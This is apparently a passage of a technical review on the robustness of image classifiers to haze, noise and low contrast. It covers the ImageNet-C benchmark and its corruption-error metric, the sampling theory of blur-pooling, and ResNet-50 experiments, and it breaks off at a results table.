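# Robustness of image classifiers to haze, noise and low contrast in safety-critical perception

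## What haze, noise and low contrast do to an image, and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a category, such as "stop sign" or "tabby cat". Almost every modern classifier is a neural network, a long sequence of calculations that uses millions of numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights until the outputs match the labels on a large set of example photographs. The usual set is ImageNet, whose standard version has 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 categories. A network's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered validation photographs that it labels correctly.

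Cameras on cars, drones and industrial machines have to work in fog, at dusk and with cheap sensors, and misclassifying an image can lead to injury. Researchers call a change to an image a corruption if it leaves the correct label the same and no attacker chose it. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) distinguish corruption robustness, which is average accuracy over changes that occur in the world, from adversarial robustness, which is accuracy against the worst small change tailored to the network.

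Haze, noise and low contrast routinely corrupt images from outdoor cameras. One proposed defence, blur-pooling, changes the network's architecture to smooth its internal images before shrinking them, so that fine detail does not turn into false coarse detail (aliasing). Whether blurring should help against haze or noise depends on how each changes the image's pixel values.

### Inside a convolutional network

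A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, often scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixel values under the kernel by the weights and adds up the products. A kernel with weights of −1 and +1 side by side gives the difference between two neighbouring pixels, which is zero on a blank wall and large at the edge of a door. The grid of results is called a feature map. A layer computes many feature maps, each with its own kernel, and then typically replaces negative values with zero (ReLU). Kernels in later layers combine edges into corners, textures and parts of objects, and the end of the network turns the last feature maps into one score per category.

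Feature maps shrink as they pass through a network, which is called downsampling. Strided convolution and pooling both do this. The stride is the number of positions a kernel moves at each step, so at stride 2 the network evaluates only every second position across and down and keeps a quarter of the values. Pooling replaces each small block of values with their average or maximum. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) shows that max-pooling is equivalent to taking the maximum at every position and then keeping only every second result, so it ends in the same subsampling as a strided convolution. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that is the default test network in this field, downsamples five times, with four strided convolutions and one max-pooling step. Each halves the width and height, so an image 224 pixels wide ends as a map 7 values wide.

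Spatial frequency is how fast brightness varies across a picture. A sky that pales toward the horizon is low-frequency, and the weave of a jacket is high-frequency. The highest frequency a pixel grid can hold is an alternation between light and dark from one pixel to the next. Any picture is a sum of waves at different frequencies, so it is possible to measure the share of its variation that is at low frequencies. Cohen and Gilmore (2026) compute this share in *ConwayNet*, with a cutoff at a quarter of the highest frequency. It is close to 1 for a smooth map and close to 0 for a salt-and-pepper one. Pure random noise would score about 0.1, because it has equal power at every frequency and about a tenth of the available frequencies are below the cutoff.

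### Haze

Two things happen to light on its way through haze to a camera. Particles in the air scatter some of the object's light out of the line of sight, and the same particles scatter daylight into it. Meteorologists call this added veil airlight. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, simulate fog with the standard formula, which in the symbols most common in the dehazing literature reads:

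I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d)

J is the brightness a point would have in clear air, I is the brightness that reaches the camera, and A is the brightness of the airlight. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that arrives. It depends on the distance d and the attenuation coefficient β, which is larger in thicker fog.

Now take two neighbouring points at the same distance, one on a dark coat and one on the wall just behind it. Both pick up the same airlight, so the A term cancels on subtraction:

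I₁ − I₂ = t·(J₁ − J₂)

Haze multiplies the contrast between two objects at the same distance by t, the fraction of their light that reaches the camera without being scattered. Since t falls exponentially with distance, the remaining contrast halves every 0.69/β metres, where β is the scattering coefficient of the haze. The meteorologist Koschmieder published the equivalent law in 1924 for an object against the horizon sky.

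Calculating β from visibility requires a definition of visibility. *Measurement of Visibility*, a chapter of World Meteorological Organization guidance, defines the meteorological optical range as the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength. Setting t = 0.05 in the formula gives a range of 2.996/β. If visibility is 100 m, β is about 0.03 per metre. An object 10 m away then keeps 74% of its contrast (exp(−0.3)), and one 50 m away keeps 22% (exp(−1.5)).

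Suppose the coat has a brightness of 0.1, the wall 0.5 and the airlight 0.8. In clear air the coat and wall differ by 0.40. At 10 m in this fog the camera receives 0.28 from the coat and 0.58 from the wall, a difference of 0.30. At 50 m it receives 0.64 and 0.73, a difference of 0.09. Both surfaces also appear much brighter, so a classifier trained on dark coats receives an image of a pale one. At 100 m the difference is 0.02, or about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

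Fog is defined as visibility below 1 km, which means β of at least 0.003. A visibility of 100 m is thick fog but not extraordinary. For comparison, *SynFog* (2024), a set of simulated driving images, uses settings that correspond to 600, 300 and 150 m. The 5% threshold is a convention based on human vision. Koschmieder proposed 2%, under which the 100 m fog would have a visibility of about 131 m, and other proposals in the WMO chapter range from under 1% to 20%. A classifier's limit need not match any of these figures. The formula also assumes an even haze and a single value of A across the whole scene. The second assumption generally holds only by day, because street lamps light the haze unevenly at night.

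### Noise and low contrast

Gaussian noise adds a random number to every pixel value:

I = J + n, with n drawn from a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation σ

The noise is drawn independently for each pixel and each colour. Resulting values below 0 are set to 0, and those above 1 are set to 1. A camera produces similar noise in poor light, when the sensor detects few photons and the electronics amplify a weak signal.

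Apart from the effect of the cut-off, noise does not change the average difference between the coat and the wall, but it makes any single measurement of that difference unreliable. When the kernel subtracts one pixel from its neighbour, its output contains the noise of both, with a standard deviation of √2·σ, or 0.11 at σ = 0.08. In clear air the coat's edge measures 0.40, well above this noise level. At 50 m in the fog the same edge measures only 0.09, which is below it. Haze adds no noise, but it can weaken a clearly detectable edge until it is smaller than the noise.

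Contrast reduction pulls every value toward the average:

I = m + c·(J − m)

Here m is the mean of the picture, taken separately for each colour, and c is a number between 0 and 1. Every difference between two pixels shrinks by the factor c, at every spatial frequency. The formula can be rearranged as I = c·J + (1 − c)·m, which is the haze formula with an airlight equal to the mean colour and a transmission of c at every pixel, regardless of distance. In exact arithmetic, subtracting the mean, dividing by c and adding the mean back recovers the original. But image files store rounded values. At c = 0.05, a picture that used all 256 brightness levels has about 13 left, and stretching the contrast cannot restore the gradations that rounding removed.

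### How ImageNet-C makes its pictures

Most of the evidence on corruption robustness comes from one benchmark, ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it by applying 15 corruptions, at five severities each, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, which produced 3.75 million test images. The corruptions are three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four kinds of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Under the benchmark's rules, researchers should test on these images but not train on them. The paper describes the corruptions in words, and the accompanying code contains the severity settings. The settings below are for full-size images and come from an adapted copy of that code in yamle, a Python library.

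| Severity | Gaussian noise, σ | Contrast, c | Fog, strength k | Original contrast left by the fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 25% |

*Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) tests models that answer questions about pictures on eight of the corruptions, and lists the same values for noise and contrast. These settings are harsh. Even the mildest contrast level removes 60% of the contrast, as much as the 100 m fog would remove from an object 31 m away. The most severe level corresponds to an object at the limit of visibility.

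The fog needs a closer look. The program generates a random cloud pattern P with values between 0 and 1, adds k times the pattern to the picture, and rescales the sum. For a picture whose brightest value is 1, the result is

I = t·J + (1 − t)·P, with t = 1/(1 + k)

This looks like the haze formula, and the last column of the table is t. But the program takes no distances as input, so it uses one t for the whole picture and veils a lorry on the horizon as much as a bollard next to the camera. Physical simulation of the kind Sakaridis and colleagues do requires a distance for every pixel, which ImageNet does not provide. Using a single t matters less for a photograph of one centred object, because the whole object is at roughly one distance, but it makes the background unrealistic. Real fog fades the background more than the object, and can even make a nearby dark shape stand out more from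 the clutter behind it.

The airlight also differs, because uniform haze adds a flat grey whereas ImageNet-C adds a textured cloud. The program builds the cloud from coarse to fine, with random variation at each scale. Each time the scale halves, this variation falls to a quarter at severity 1 but only to about half at severity 5, which makes the cloud rougher. Severities 3 and 4 have the same strength k and differ only in this roughness. The score therefore cannot show whether a network that improves on ImageNet-C's fog has become more robust to faded contrast or to a rough overlay.

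Severity numbers are not reliably comparable across corruptions, implementations or image sizes. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured how far each level moves an image from the original. They found that the levels are unevenly spaced and that "severity 3" can mean quite different amounts of damage for different corruptions, or for two implementations of the same corruption. In the yamle code, the strongest noise for images of 32 pixels or less is σ = 0.10, which falls between the first and second severities for full-size images, and the strongest fog for small images is only as strong as the weakest fog for large ones. Results on the small-image versions of the benchmark therefore reflect milder conditions at the same severity number.

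At the highest severity, an image may no longer show what its label names. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a network's internal representations, leaves out severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object. We learn little about a network from an error on an image that nobody could classify, but the standard score counts it like any other error.

### Corruption error

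That score starts from plain error rates. For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early and fairly weak network from 2012:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅ of the network) / (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅ of AlexNet)

A classifier's corruption error (CE) is its error on one type of corruption divided by AlexNet's, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100 on every corruption, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. For example, AlexNet averages 81.9% error in fog but 56.5% under changes of brightness. The mean of the 15 CEs is the mCE.

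ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7. Multiplying its CEs by AlexNet's errors converts them back to ordinary error rates, which are easier to understand. ResNet-50's error on clean images is 23.9%.

| Corruption | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's average error | Points of accuracy lost from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80 | about 71% | about 47 |
| Fog | 81.9% | 66 | about 54% | about 30 |
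| Contrast | 85.3% | 71 | about 61% | about 37 |

The mCE does not take the last column into account, which is a weakness of the score. Suppose AlexNet averages 80% error on some corruption. Network X gets 30% of clean images and 60% of corrupted ones wrong, so its CE is 75. Network Y gets 20% and 50% wrong, so its CE is 62.5. Y looks far more robust, but corruption raises both networks' error by exactly 30 points. Y has the lower CE because it was already more accurate on clean images.

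In Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, going from ResNet-18 to the deeper ResNet-50 lowers clean error from 30.2% to 23.9% and mCE from 84.7 to 76.7. They also compute a relative CE, which subtracts clean error from every term in the numerator and denominator before dividing. On the mean of this measure, relative mCE, ResNet-50 is marginally worse than ResNet-18 (105.0 against 103.9), and both are worse than AlexNet at 100. They conclude that higher clean accuracy explains most of the improvement across the architectures they compared. A change of architecture can evidently also add some robustness that clean accuracy does not account for. DenseNet-121, which passes each layer's output directly to many later layers, has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6%) but a lower mCE (73.4) and a much lower relative mCE (92.8).

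The relative measure can also mislead, because a network that is wrong on nearly every clean image has little accuracy to lose. One that labels every picture "tabby cat" would show almost no drop. The error rate in fog is the right measure for deciding whether a machine may drive in fog, whatever produced the improvement. Testing whether a particular modification helped in fog also requires the drop from clean accuracy, and preferably a comparison with the unmodified network trained with the same code and settings.

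The mCE weights all 15 corruptions equally, even though Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness with each corruption weighted by how often it occurs in the world. Three of the 15 are types of noise, so noise counts three times as much as fog or contrast. A modification that lowered the CE by 15 points on each type of noise and raised it by 15 points on fog, with no other change, would improve the mCE by 2 points.

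A method can reduce errors on one corruption but increase them on others, or reduce them on all corruptions by different amounts. When Hendrycks and Dietterich put a noise-removal step in front of ResNet-50, its mean corruption error (mCE) rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They thought the likely cause was that the step slightly blurred images with other corruptions, which cancelled the gains on noise. According to *The Many Faces* (2021), training ResNet-50 first on ImageNet-21K, a much larger dataset, cut its mCE by 10.9 points. Corruption error fell by 19 points for Gaussian noise and 18 for contrast, but only 5 for fog.

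A manufacturer that chooses a network by its clean accuracy or mCE is therefore assuming that a better score means better performance under each of haze, noise and low contrast separately, and in scenes where the haze thickens with distance.

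## Theory of filtering before downsampling, and what it predicts for noise and contrast

Blur-pooling changes only the steps where a network downsamples its feature maps, by blurring them first. The argument for it comes from sampling theory, which we can use to calculate how much noise the blur removes. The theory also shows that the blur does not directly restore faded contrast.

### Aliasing and the Nyquist condition

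Suppose a row of pixels alternates between dark and light: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Keeping every second pixel gives 0, 0, 0, or 1, 1, 1 if we start one pixel later. Both results lose the alternating pattern and show a uniform brightness that differs from the row's average of 0.5. When samples are too far apart, high frequencies appear as false low ones, which is called aliasing.

Less extreme patterns alias too. Stripes that repeat every 2.5 pixels, sampled at every second pixel, give the same values as stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, so the two patterns can't be told apart after sampling.

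To rule this out, there must be more than two samples in each cycle of the finest wave in the signal, which is the Nyquist condition. At stride 2 the samples are two pixels apart, so every wave must take more than four pixels to repeat. The limit applies both across and down, so only a quarter of the frequencies on the original grid satisfy it. Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, write out what happens to the rest. Let X be the strengths of all the waves in a map (its Fourier transform), cut into four equal blocks. After downsampling by two, the strengths are

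X′ = (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) / 4

Each value in X′ mixes one wave that belongs at that frequency with three finer ones that do not.

The standard remedy is to apply a low-pass filter, a blur that keeps slow changes and weakens rapid ones, just before sampling. The blur removes fine detail that would otherwise appear in the smaller map as false coarse structure. It does not save any information overall. As *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) points out, a smaller map has fewer values with or without a blur, so many different inputs must produce the same output.

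### How blur-pooling works

Zhang illustrates the problem with the one-dimensional feature map 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max-pooling with a window of two and a stride of two takes the larger value of each pair and gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the input by one position changes the output to 1, 1, 1, 1, so the alternating pattern is lost.

Taking the maximum at every position before sampling, and treating the pattern as continuing beyond its ends, gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The two outputs above are the odd-numbered and even-numbered values of this sequence. Replacing each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour blurs the sequence to 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, and so on. Sampling every second value then gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 from one starting point and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 from the other. The two outputs now differ by 0.25 at each position, whereas without the blur they differed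 by as much as 1.

The sequence of maxima is the sum of a constant 0.75, a wave that repeats every four positions, and a term that alternates between −0.25 and +0.25. Sampling turns the alternating term into a constant, −0.25 or +0.25 depending on the starting point, which is why the original outputs averaged 0.5 and 1. The blur removes this term, so both outputs average 0.75. The two outputs still differ because the blur only halves the four-position wave, which is exactly at the Nyquist limit.

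Zhang applies this to the three common ways of downsampling:

- Max-pooling becomes a maximum at every position, then a blur, then subsampling.
- Strided convolution followed by ReLU becomes a convolution at stride 1, then ReLU, then a blur and subsampling.
- Average pooling, which is already a blur with equal weights, becomes a smoother blur and subsampling.

The blur weights are fixed, so the method adds no trainable parameters. Zhang's three main filters are Rect-2, with weights 1, 1; Tri-3, with weights 1, 2, 1; and Bin-5, with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Each filter's weights are divided by their total so they sum to one. Multiplying the weights as a column by the same weights as a row gives the two-dimensional filter. For Tri-3, this is a 3×3 grid with 4/16 in the centre, 2/16 at the sides and 1/16 in the corners.

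The filters multiply the amplitude of a wave along one axis, with frequency ω in radians per pixel, by cos(ω/2), cos²(ω/2) and cos⁴(ω/2) respectively. The table gives the fraction of the amplitude that remains.

| Filter | Wave repeating every 8 pixels | Every 4 pixels (the limit at stride 2) | Every 2 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rect-2 | 92% | 71% | 0% |
| Tri-3 | 85% | 50% | 0% |
| Bin-5 | 73% | 25% | 0% |

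None of the filters cuts off sharply at the limit. Bin-5 suppresses aliasing best, but it also removes 27% of a wave that the smaller map could have represented.

Filtering adds a modest amount of computation. In VGG, an older convolutional network, taking the maximum at every position and applying a 3×3 blur lengthened a forward pass on 32-pixel images by 8.5%. Zhang leaves the first strided convolution of ResNet unfiltered because running it at stride 1 on the full-size image would require too much computation.

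### Where the filter belongs

Blurring removes useful detail along with potential aliases, so it matters where in the network it is applied. Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, argue that a fixed filter should be used only where the network cannot learn one.

A convolution with a 1×1 kernel multiplies every value by the same number, so it scales all frequencies equally and cannot act as a low-pass filter, whatever weights it learns. A kernel needs a width of at least two to weaken high frequencies more than low ones, and a wider kernel can separate them more sharply. A perfect cutoff would need a kernel as wide as the image. Several small kernels applied in succession can act as one large filter, provided no operation between them creates new high frequencies.

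ReLU creates high frequencies, so Vasconcelos and colleagues trace back from each subsampling step to the last ReLU or skip connection before it, and ask whether the convolutions in between are wide enough to filter them out. A skip connection adds a copy of a block's input to the block's output. When a block halves the width and height of its feature map, the copy has to shrink too. ResNet shrinks it with a 1×1 convolution at stride 2, which reads only one value in four. ResNet's first layer, by contrast, has 7×7 kernels, which are large enough to learn a blur.

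The argument was tested by training ResNet-50 with filters at one location at a time and measuring accuracy on clean images. The unmodified network scored 76.49%. Each result below is the average of three training runs, with filters placed directly after the named operation.

| Location of the filters | 3-wide filter | 7-wide filter |
|---|---|---|
| Strided skip connections | 77.15% | 76.83% |
| Strided convolutions inside blocks | 76.88% | 76.74% |
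| Max-pooling | 76.56% | 76.35% |
| First convolution (7×7) | 76.10% | 75.47% |
| All convolutions | 73.91% | 68.00% |

As predicted, the largest gain is at the skip connections, while blurring everywhere lowers accuracy by up to 8.5 points. Filtering all the strided steps except the first convolution gave 77.47% accuracy. EfficientNet-B0, which subsamples through 3×3 kernels and has no strided skip connections, gained only 0.25 points, which is also consistent with the prediction. The loss at the first convolution is weaker evidence, because it could mean either that the layer had already learned to filter or that it had not and the blur destroyed detail that later layers needed.

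A network that can learn an anti-aliasing filter does not necessarily learn one, apparently because ordinary training gives it little incentive to prevent aliasing. Ribeiro and Schön classified every frequency component in the downsampled maps of a trained ResNet-34 by the source of its strength. About half contained a substantial contribution from aliasing, and the share was almost identical for correctly and incorrectly classified images. When Zhang let training adjust the blur weights, the network's outputs were less consistent under small shifts than with fixed weights.

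Given the near-identical shares, it is also unclear whether aliasing does much harm. The Nyquist condition is sufficient for recovering a signal but not always necessary, and a layer produces many feature maps, or channels, from the same input. Ribeiro and Schön trained a 20-layer ResNet to distinguish 400 wave patterns of different frequencies. It reached 99.2% accuracy even though more than half of the components in its downsampled maps were aliased. On the harder, noisier version of the task, adding channels improved performance but adding layers did not.

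Channels can compensate for each other's aliasing. For example, two kernels at stride 2 can turn neighbouring values a and b into a + b and a − b. The difference channel contains only high-frequency content and aliases badly, but no information is lost, because half the sum of the two outputs is a and half their difference is b. *Aliasing in Convnets* (Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues, 2025) generalises this for one-dimensional kernels. It proves that the input is recoverable, with bounded amplification of errors, if the channels' combined direct response exceeds their combined aliasing at every frequency. The result covers the linear part of a layer, before ReLU.

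Extra channels cannot recover the lost information at a 1×1 strided skip connection, because every channel there reads the same one position in four. The mathematics therefore supports Vasconcelos and colleagues on skip connections more firmly than it supports a general rule that aliasing is harmful. Ribeiro and Schön's ImageNet measurement used clean and adversarial images, so it doesn't show how much aliasing matters when the input is noisy.

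Researchers also disagree about whether to blur before or after ReLU. Zhang blurs after it, whereas Vasconcelos and colleagues blur and subsample before it. They reason that the high frequencies ReLU creates are harmless until the next subsampling step, so blurring them immediately discards detail too soon. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) gives reason to doubt that they are harmless, because ReLU can create arbitrarily high frequencies and a grid of any finite resolution must alias some of them immediately. Filtering at the strided steps cannot remove this aliasing. *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also counts ReLU as a source of aliasing, alongside max-pooling and subsampling.

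### How much noise a filter removes

Let the input be a clean map plus noise, with an independent random number nᵢ of standard deviation σ at every position. A filter with weights wᵢ computes a weighted sum, so the noise in its output is Σ wᵢnᵢ. The variances of independent random numbers add, and multiplying a random number by w multiplies its variance by w². Hence

output noise variance = σ² · Σ wᵢ²

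The noise gain, the factor by which filtering multiplies the noise variance, is the sum of the squared weights. For Tri-3 in one dimension it is (1 + 4 + 1)/16 = 0.375. In two dimensions the weights are products of the one-dimensional ones, so the noise gain is 0.375² and the standard deviation falls to 37.5% of σ. The same calculation gives 50% for Rect-2 and 70/256, or about 27%, for Bin-5. Subsampling afterwards does not change these figures, since each remaining value is as noisy as before.

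Only part of this reduction comes from preventing aliasing. Independent (white) noise has equal power at all frequencies, so a perfect anti-aliasing filter, which passes only the quarter of frequencies that the smaller map can hold, would leave a quarter of the noise power, or half the standard deviation. Tri-3 and Bin-5 go below 50% because they also weaken frequencies that the smaller map can hold. This ordinary smoothing weakens the picture's detail at those frequencies as much as the noise. Overall, it usually removes a larger share of the noise than of the picture because, as *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* notes, most of the power in typical photographs is at low frequencies.

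Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, turn this calculation into general theorems, which they use to explain a survey of trained models. Their first theorem concerns the kernel of a network's first layer, of width k. They assume independent Gaussian noise and a kernel that is low-pass in a specific sense. For some positive constants β and δ, its response at frequency ω must satisfy

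|K(ω)| ≤ (1 + βk|ω|)^(−1−δ)

The theorem assumes that doubling a kernel's width halves its cutoff frequency. Under this assumption, the noise gain is at most C/k², where C does not depend on k. The proof sums the squared response over all frequencies. The passband narrows in proportion to 1/k in each of two directions, so its area shrinks as 1/k². A box filter achieves this rate exactly, because it gives each of k² values a weight of 1/k², and the squares of these weights sum to k² × 1/k⁴ = 1/k². Doubling the box filter's width therefore cuts the noise power to a quarter.

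The theorem depends heavily on this assumption, which Kim and colleagues checked on box and Gaussian kernels but not on trained ones. A kernel that subtracts one pixel from the next, as many first-layer kernels roughly do, doubles the noise variance and lies outside the theorem. Even with Zhang's filters, noise power falls more slowly than 1/k² as the filter grows, because most of the weight stays near the centre. The seven-wide filter of the same family leaves 36% as much noise power as Tri-3, whereas the 1/k² rule predicts 18%.

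The second theorem covers downsampling by a factor s after a low-pass filter whose width grows in proportion to s. The noise power per output value is then at most C′/s². Kim and colleagues give the example of resizing an image from 384 to 224 pixels on a side, where s is 1.71 and about 34% of the noise power should remain. The filter, not the discarding of pixels, causes all of this reduction. Ordinary resizing includes such a filter. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) finds that bicubic resizing, a standard method, and Gaussian blur have very similar effects on images. But resizing can only reduce noise that is already in the image, such as camera sensor noise, so noise that a researcher adds afterward enters the network at full strength.

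### Average pooling and max-pooling in noise

The third theorem of Kim and colleagues compares average pooling and max-pooling on a window of n values with independent Gaussian noise. Average pooling introduces no systematic error and divides the noise variance by n. Max-pooling tends to select the value that noise has raised most, so its output is too high on average. This bias is largest when the clean values are all equal, as on a blank wall. For that case, the theory gives the following errors, which simulations by Kim and colleagues matched closely.

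| Window | Average pooling, mean squared error | Max-pooling, bias | Max-pooling, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 0.25σ² | 1.03σ | 1.55σ² |
| 3×3 | 0.11σ² | 1.49σ | 2.56σ² |
| 6×6 | 0.03σ² | 2.12σ | 4.72σ² |

When one clean value in a pooling window is far above the rest, noise almost never changes which value is largest. Max-pooling then returns that value plus its noise, with no bias and a mean squared error of σ². Noise therefore raises the flat parts of a max-pooled map but leaves the average height of its strong peaks unchanged, which shrinks the difference between them.

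Kim and colleagues conclude that average pooling is more robust. They are right about the size of the error, but the theorem does not account for pooling's effect on the signal. Suppose a small feature produces a value of h at one position in a 3×3 window and zero elsewhere. Average pooling reduces the value to h/9 and the noise from σ to σ/3, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls to a third of its original value. Max-pooling keeps the peak at h. Averaging is therefore better for features that fill the window but worse for isolated ones.

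The bias also affects whether blur-pooling should blur before or after taking the maximum. Zhang blurs after. Because the blur's weights sum to one, it smooths the fluctuations in a flat region but leaves the constant bias of 1.49σ unchanged. ReLU adds a smaller bias of the same kind. Noise centred on zero averages 0.4σ once ReLU sets its negative values to zero, and a later blur cannot remove that. A Tri-3 blur before ReLU would cut it to 0.15σ. On noise alone, blurring first is better. Zhang tried blurring before the maximum on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel photographs in ten categories, and found slightly lower clean accuracy and consistency under shifts, so the best order for shifts may not be the best for noise. With the seven-wide filter, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 92.6%.

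### Faded contrast, with and without noise

Recall that contrast reduction gives I = c·J + (1 − c)·m, where m is the mean colour of the clear picture J. Blurring is linear, and blurring a constant returns the constant when the weights sum to one. So

blur(I) = c · blur(J) + (1 − c)·m

For any filter whose weights sum to one, the blurred picture has lost exactly the same fraction of its contrast as the original. The same is true of haze at a single distance, with the transmission t in place of c and the airlight A in place of m.

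The rest of the network does not automatically make up for the loss. Batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales feature maps, uses fixed values after training, so it does not stretch a faded image back to full range. Suppose that in clear air a kernel gives 0.40 at the edge of a dark coat, and the layer subtracts a learned threshold of 0.10 before ReLU. The output is 0.30. At 22% transmission the kernel gives 0.09, which is below the threshold, so the output is zero and blur-pooling cannot recover the edge.

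ImageNet-C simulates fog by adding a textured cloud to the image. A filter weakens the cloud's finest grain but leaves its coarse variation and the veil. The theory therefore predicts a clear benefit for noise, no benefit for reduced contrast or uniform haze, and at most a small benefit for the rougher settings of the synthetic fog.

When an image has both haze and noise, filtering makes the remaining contrast easier to detect, though it doesn't restore the contrast lost to haze. In the coat and wall example, with noise of standard deviation 0.08, the difference of 0.40 in clear air is 5 times the noise. At 50 m in the 100 m fog, the difference is only 0.09, or about 1.1 times the noise. Tri-3 leaves the difference at 0.09 but cuts the noise to 0.03, which raises the ratio to about 3. Rect-2 would raise it to 2.2 and Bin-5 to 4.1.

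Without a filter, the coat would have to be about 17 m away instead of 50 m to reach a ratio of 3 in this fog. This comparison holds only for objects larger than the filter, and an object covers about a third as many pixels across at 50 m as at 17 m. For a spot one pixel in size, Tri-3 keeps at most a quarter of the difference and 37.5% of the noise, so the ratio drops from 1.1 to about 0.7. For a line one pixel wide, the filter raises the ratio slightly, to at most 1.5.

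A classifier also combines many values to reach a decision. If later layers average over an object covering N pixels, plain subsampling leaves them N/4 independent values, and the noise in the average is 2σ/√N. With any of Zhang's three filters at stride 2, every original pixel contributes equally to the average, so the noise is σ/√N, half as much. For a coat 20 pixels square at 50 m, the ratio would be about 11 without a filter and 22 with one, and either should be enough. The filter matters most for small objects, which give later layers few values to average. It matters less where a strided convolution has learned to average its inputs, because the baseline then already has some of the benefit.

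### Why the calculation does not carry through a whole network

The noise gain is calculated for noise that is independent at each position, which is true at most in the input image. Every convolution mixes neighbouring values and so correlates their noise, and averaging removes less of correlated noise. Applying Tri-3 twice is the same as applying Bin-5 once. The first pass keeps 37.5% of the noise's standard deviation, but the second keeps 73% of what is left, or 46% with subsampling by two in between. Assuming that each of the five downsampling steps in ResNet-50 keeps only 37.5% would therefore greatly overstate the protection against noise.

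Real sensor noise also differs from the model because the variance of photon noise is proportional to brightness. Kim and colleagues show that photon noise still scales the same way with filter width in patches of roughly constant brightness. But haze brightens dark objects. At 50 m in the fog described above, the coat appears 6.4 times as bright as in clear air, so at the same exposure its photon noise has about 2.5 times the standard deviation. An example with fixed noise therefore understates the noise on dark objects in daylight fog.

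ReLU also breaks the calculation because, unlike a linear filter, it creates new frequencies. The wave 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, which repeats every six pixels, satisfies the Nyquist condition for stride 2. ReLU turns it into 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, which contains a new wave that repeats every three pixels and has a third of the amplitude of what remains of the original. This new wave aliases at the next subsampling step. Vasconcelos and colleagues show that smooth alternatives to ReLU, such as Swish, create high frequencies that die away much faster. They also note that no new frequencies arise where the inputs are all positive or all negative. The amount of aliasing therefore depends on the image, and a corruption that shifts values across zero can change it.

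The other weights also adapt to the filter during training. Zhang found that VGG trained on CIFAR-10 learned smoother kernels throughout the network when it included blur-pooling. An anti-aliased network therefore detects somewhat different features from the original, which could improve or worsen its accuracy on faded images even though the filter itself does not affect the loss of contrast.

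## Controlled experiments with blur-pooling on ImageNet-C

Sampling theory predicts that blur-pooling should help with noise, do nothing directly for reduced contrast, and help only a little with ImageNet-C's fog. Several groups have tested this by training the same network with and without the filters. Noise errors fell in most of these tests. The results for fog and contrast vary with the filter, and even more with which unmodified network is used as the baseline.

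### Zhang's test of ResNet-50

Zhang used the pretrained networks that come with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, as baselines and trained anti-aliased versions with PyTorch's standard schedules. In ResNet-50, the blur filters go at the max-pooling step and at every strided convolution except the first. If everything else is equal, a difference between the two networks comes from either the filters or chance in training, such as the random starting weights. Zhang gives only one result per network, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how much results vary by chance.

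Clean accuracy rose in all 27 combinations of nine networks and three filters, by between 0.03 points (AlexNet with Bin-5) and 1.95 points (ResNet-18 with Tri-3). Bin-5 raised ResNet-50 from 76.16% to 77.04%, closing most of the gap to ResNet-101, which has twice as many layers and scores 77.37%. Zhang had expected that blurring might lower accuracy, since it removes information.

The ImageNet-C results are for ResNet-50 only. The table gives plain error rates averaged over the five severities, with the mCE in the last row.

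| Test images | Unmodified | Rect-2 | Tri-3 | Bin-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 23.84% | 23.19% | 23.17% | 22.96% |
| Gaussian noise | 68.70% | 65.81% | 63.86% | 64.31% |
| Fog | 54.61% | 54.95% | 54.40% | 51.84% |
| Contrast | 61.25% | 60.25% | 58.09% | 58.12% |
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | 60.57% | 59.54% | 58.35% | 58.14% |
| mCE | 76.4 | 75.2 | 73.7 | 73.4 |

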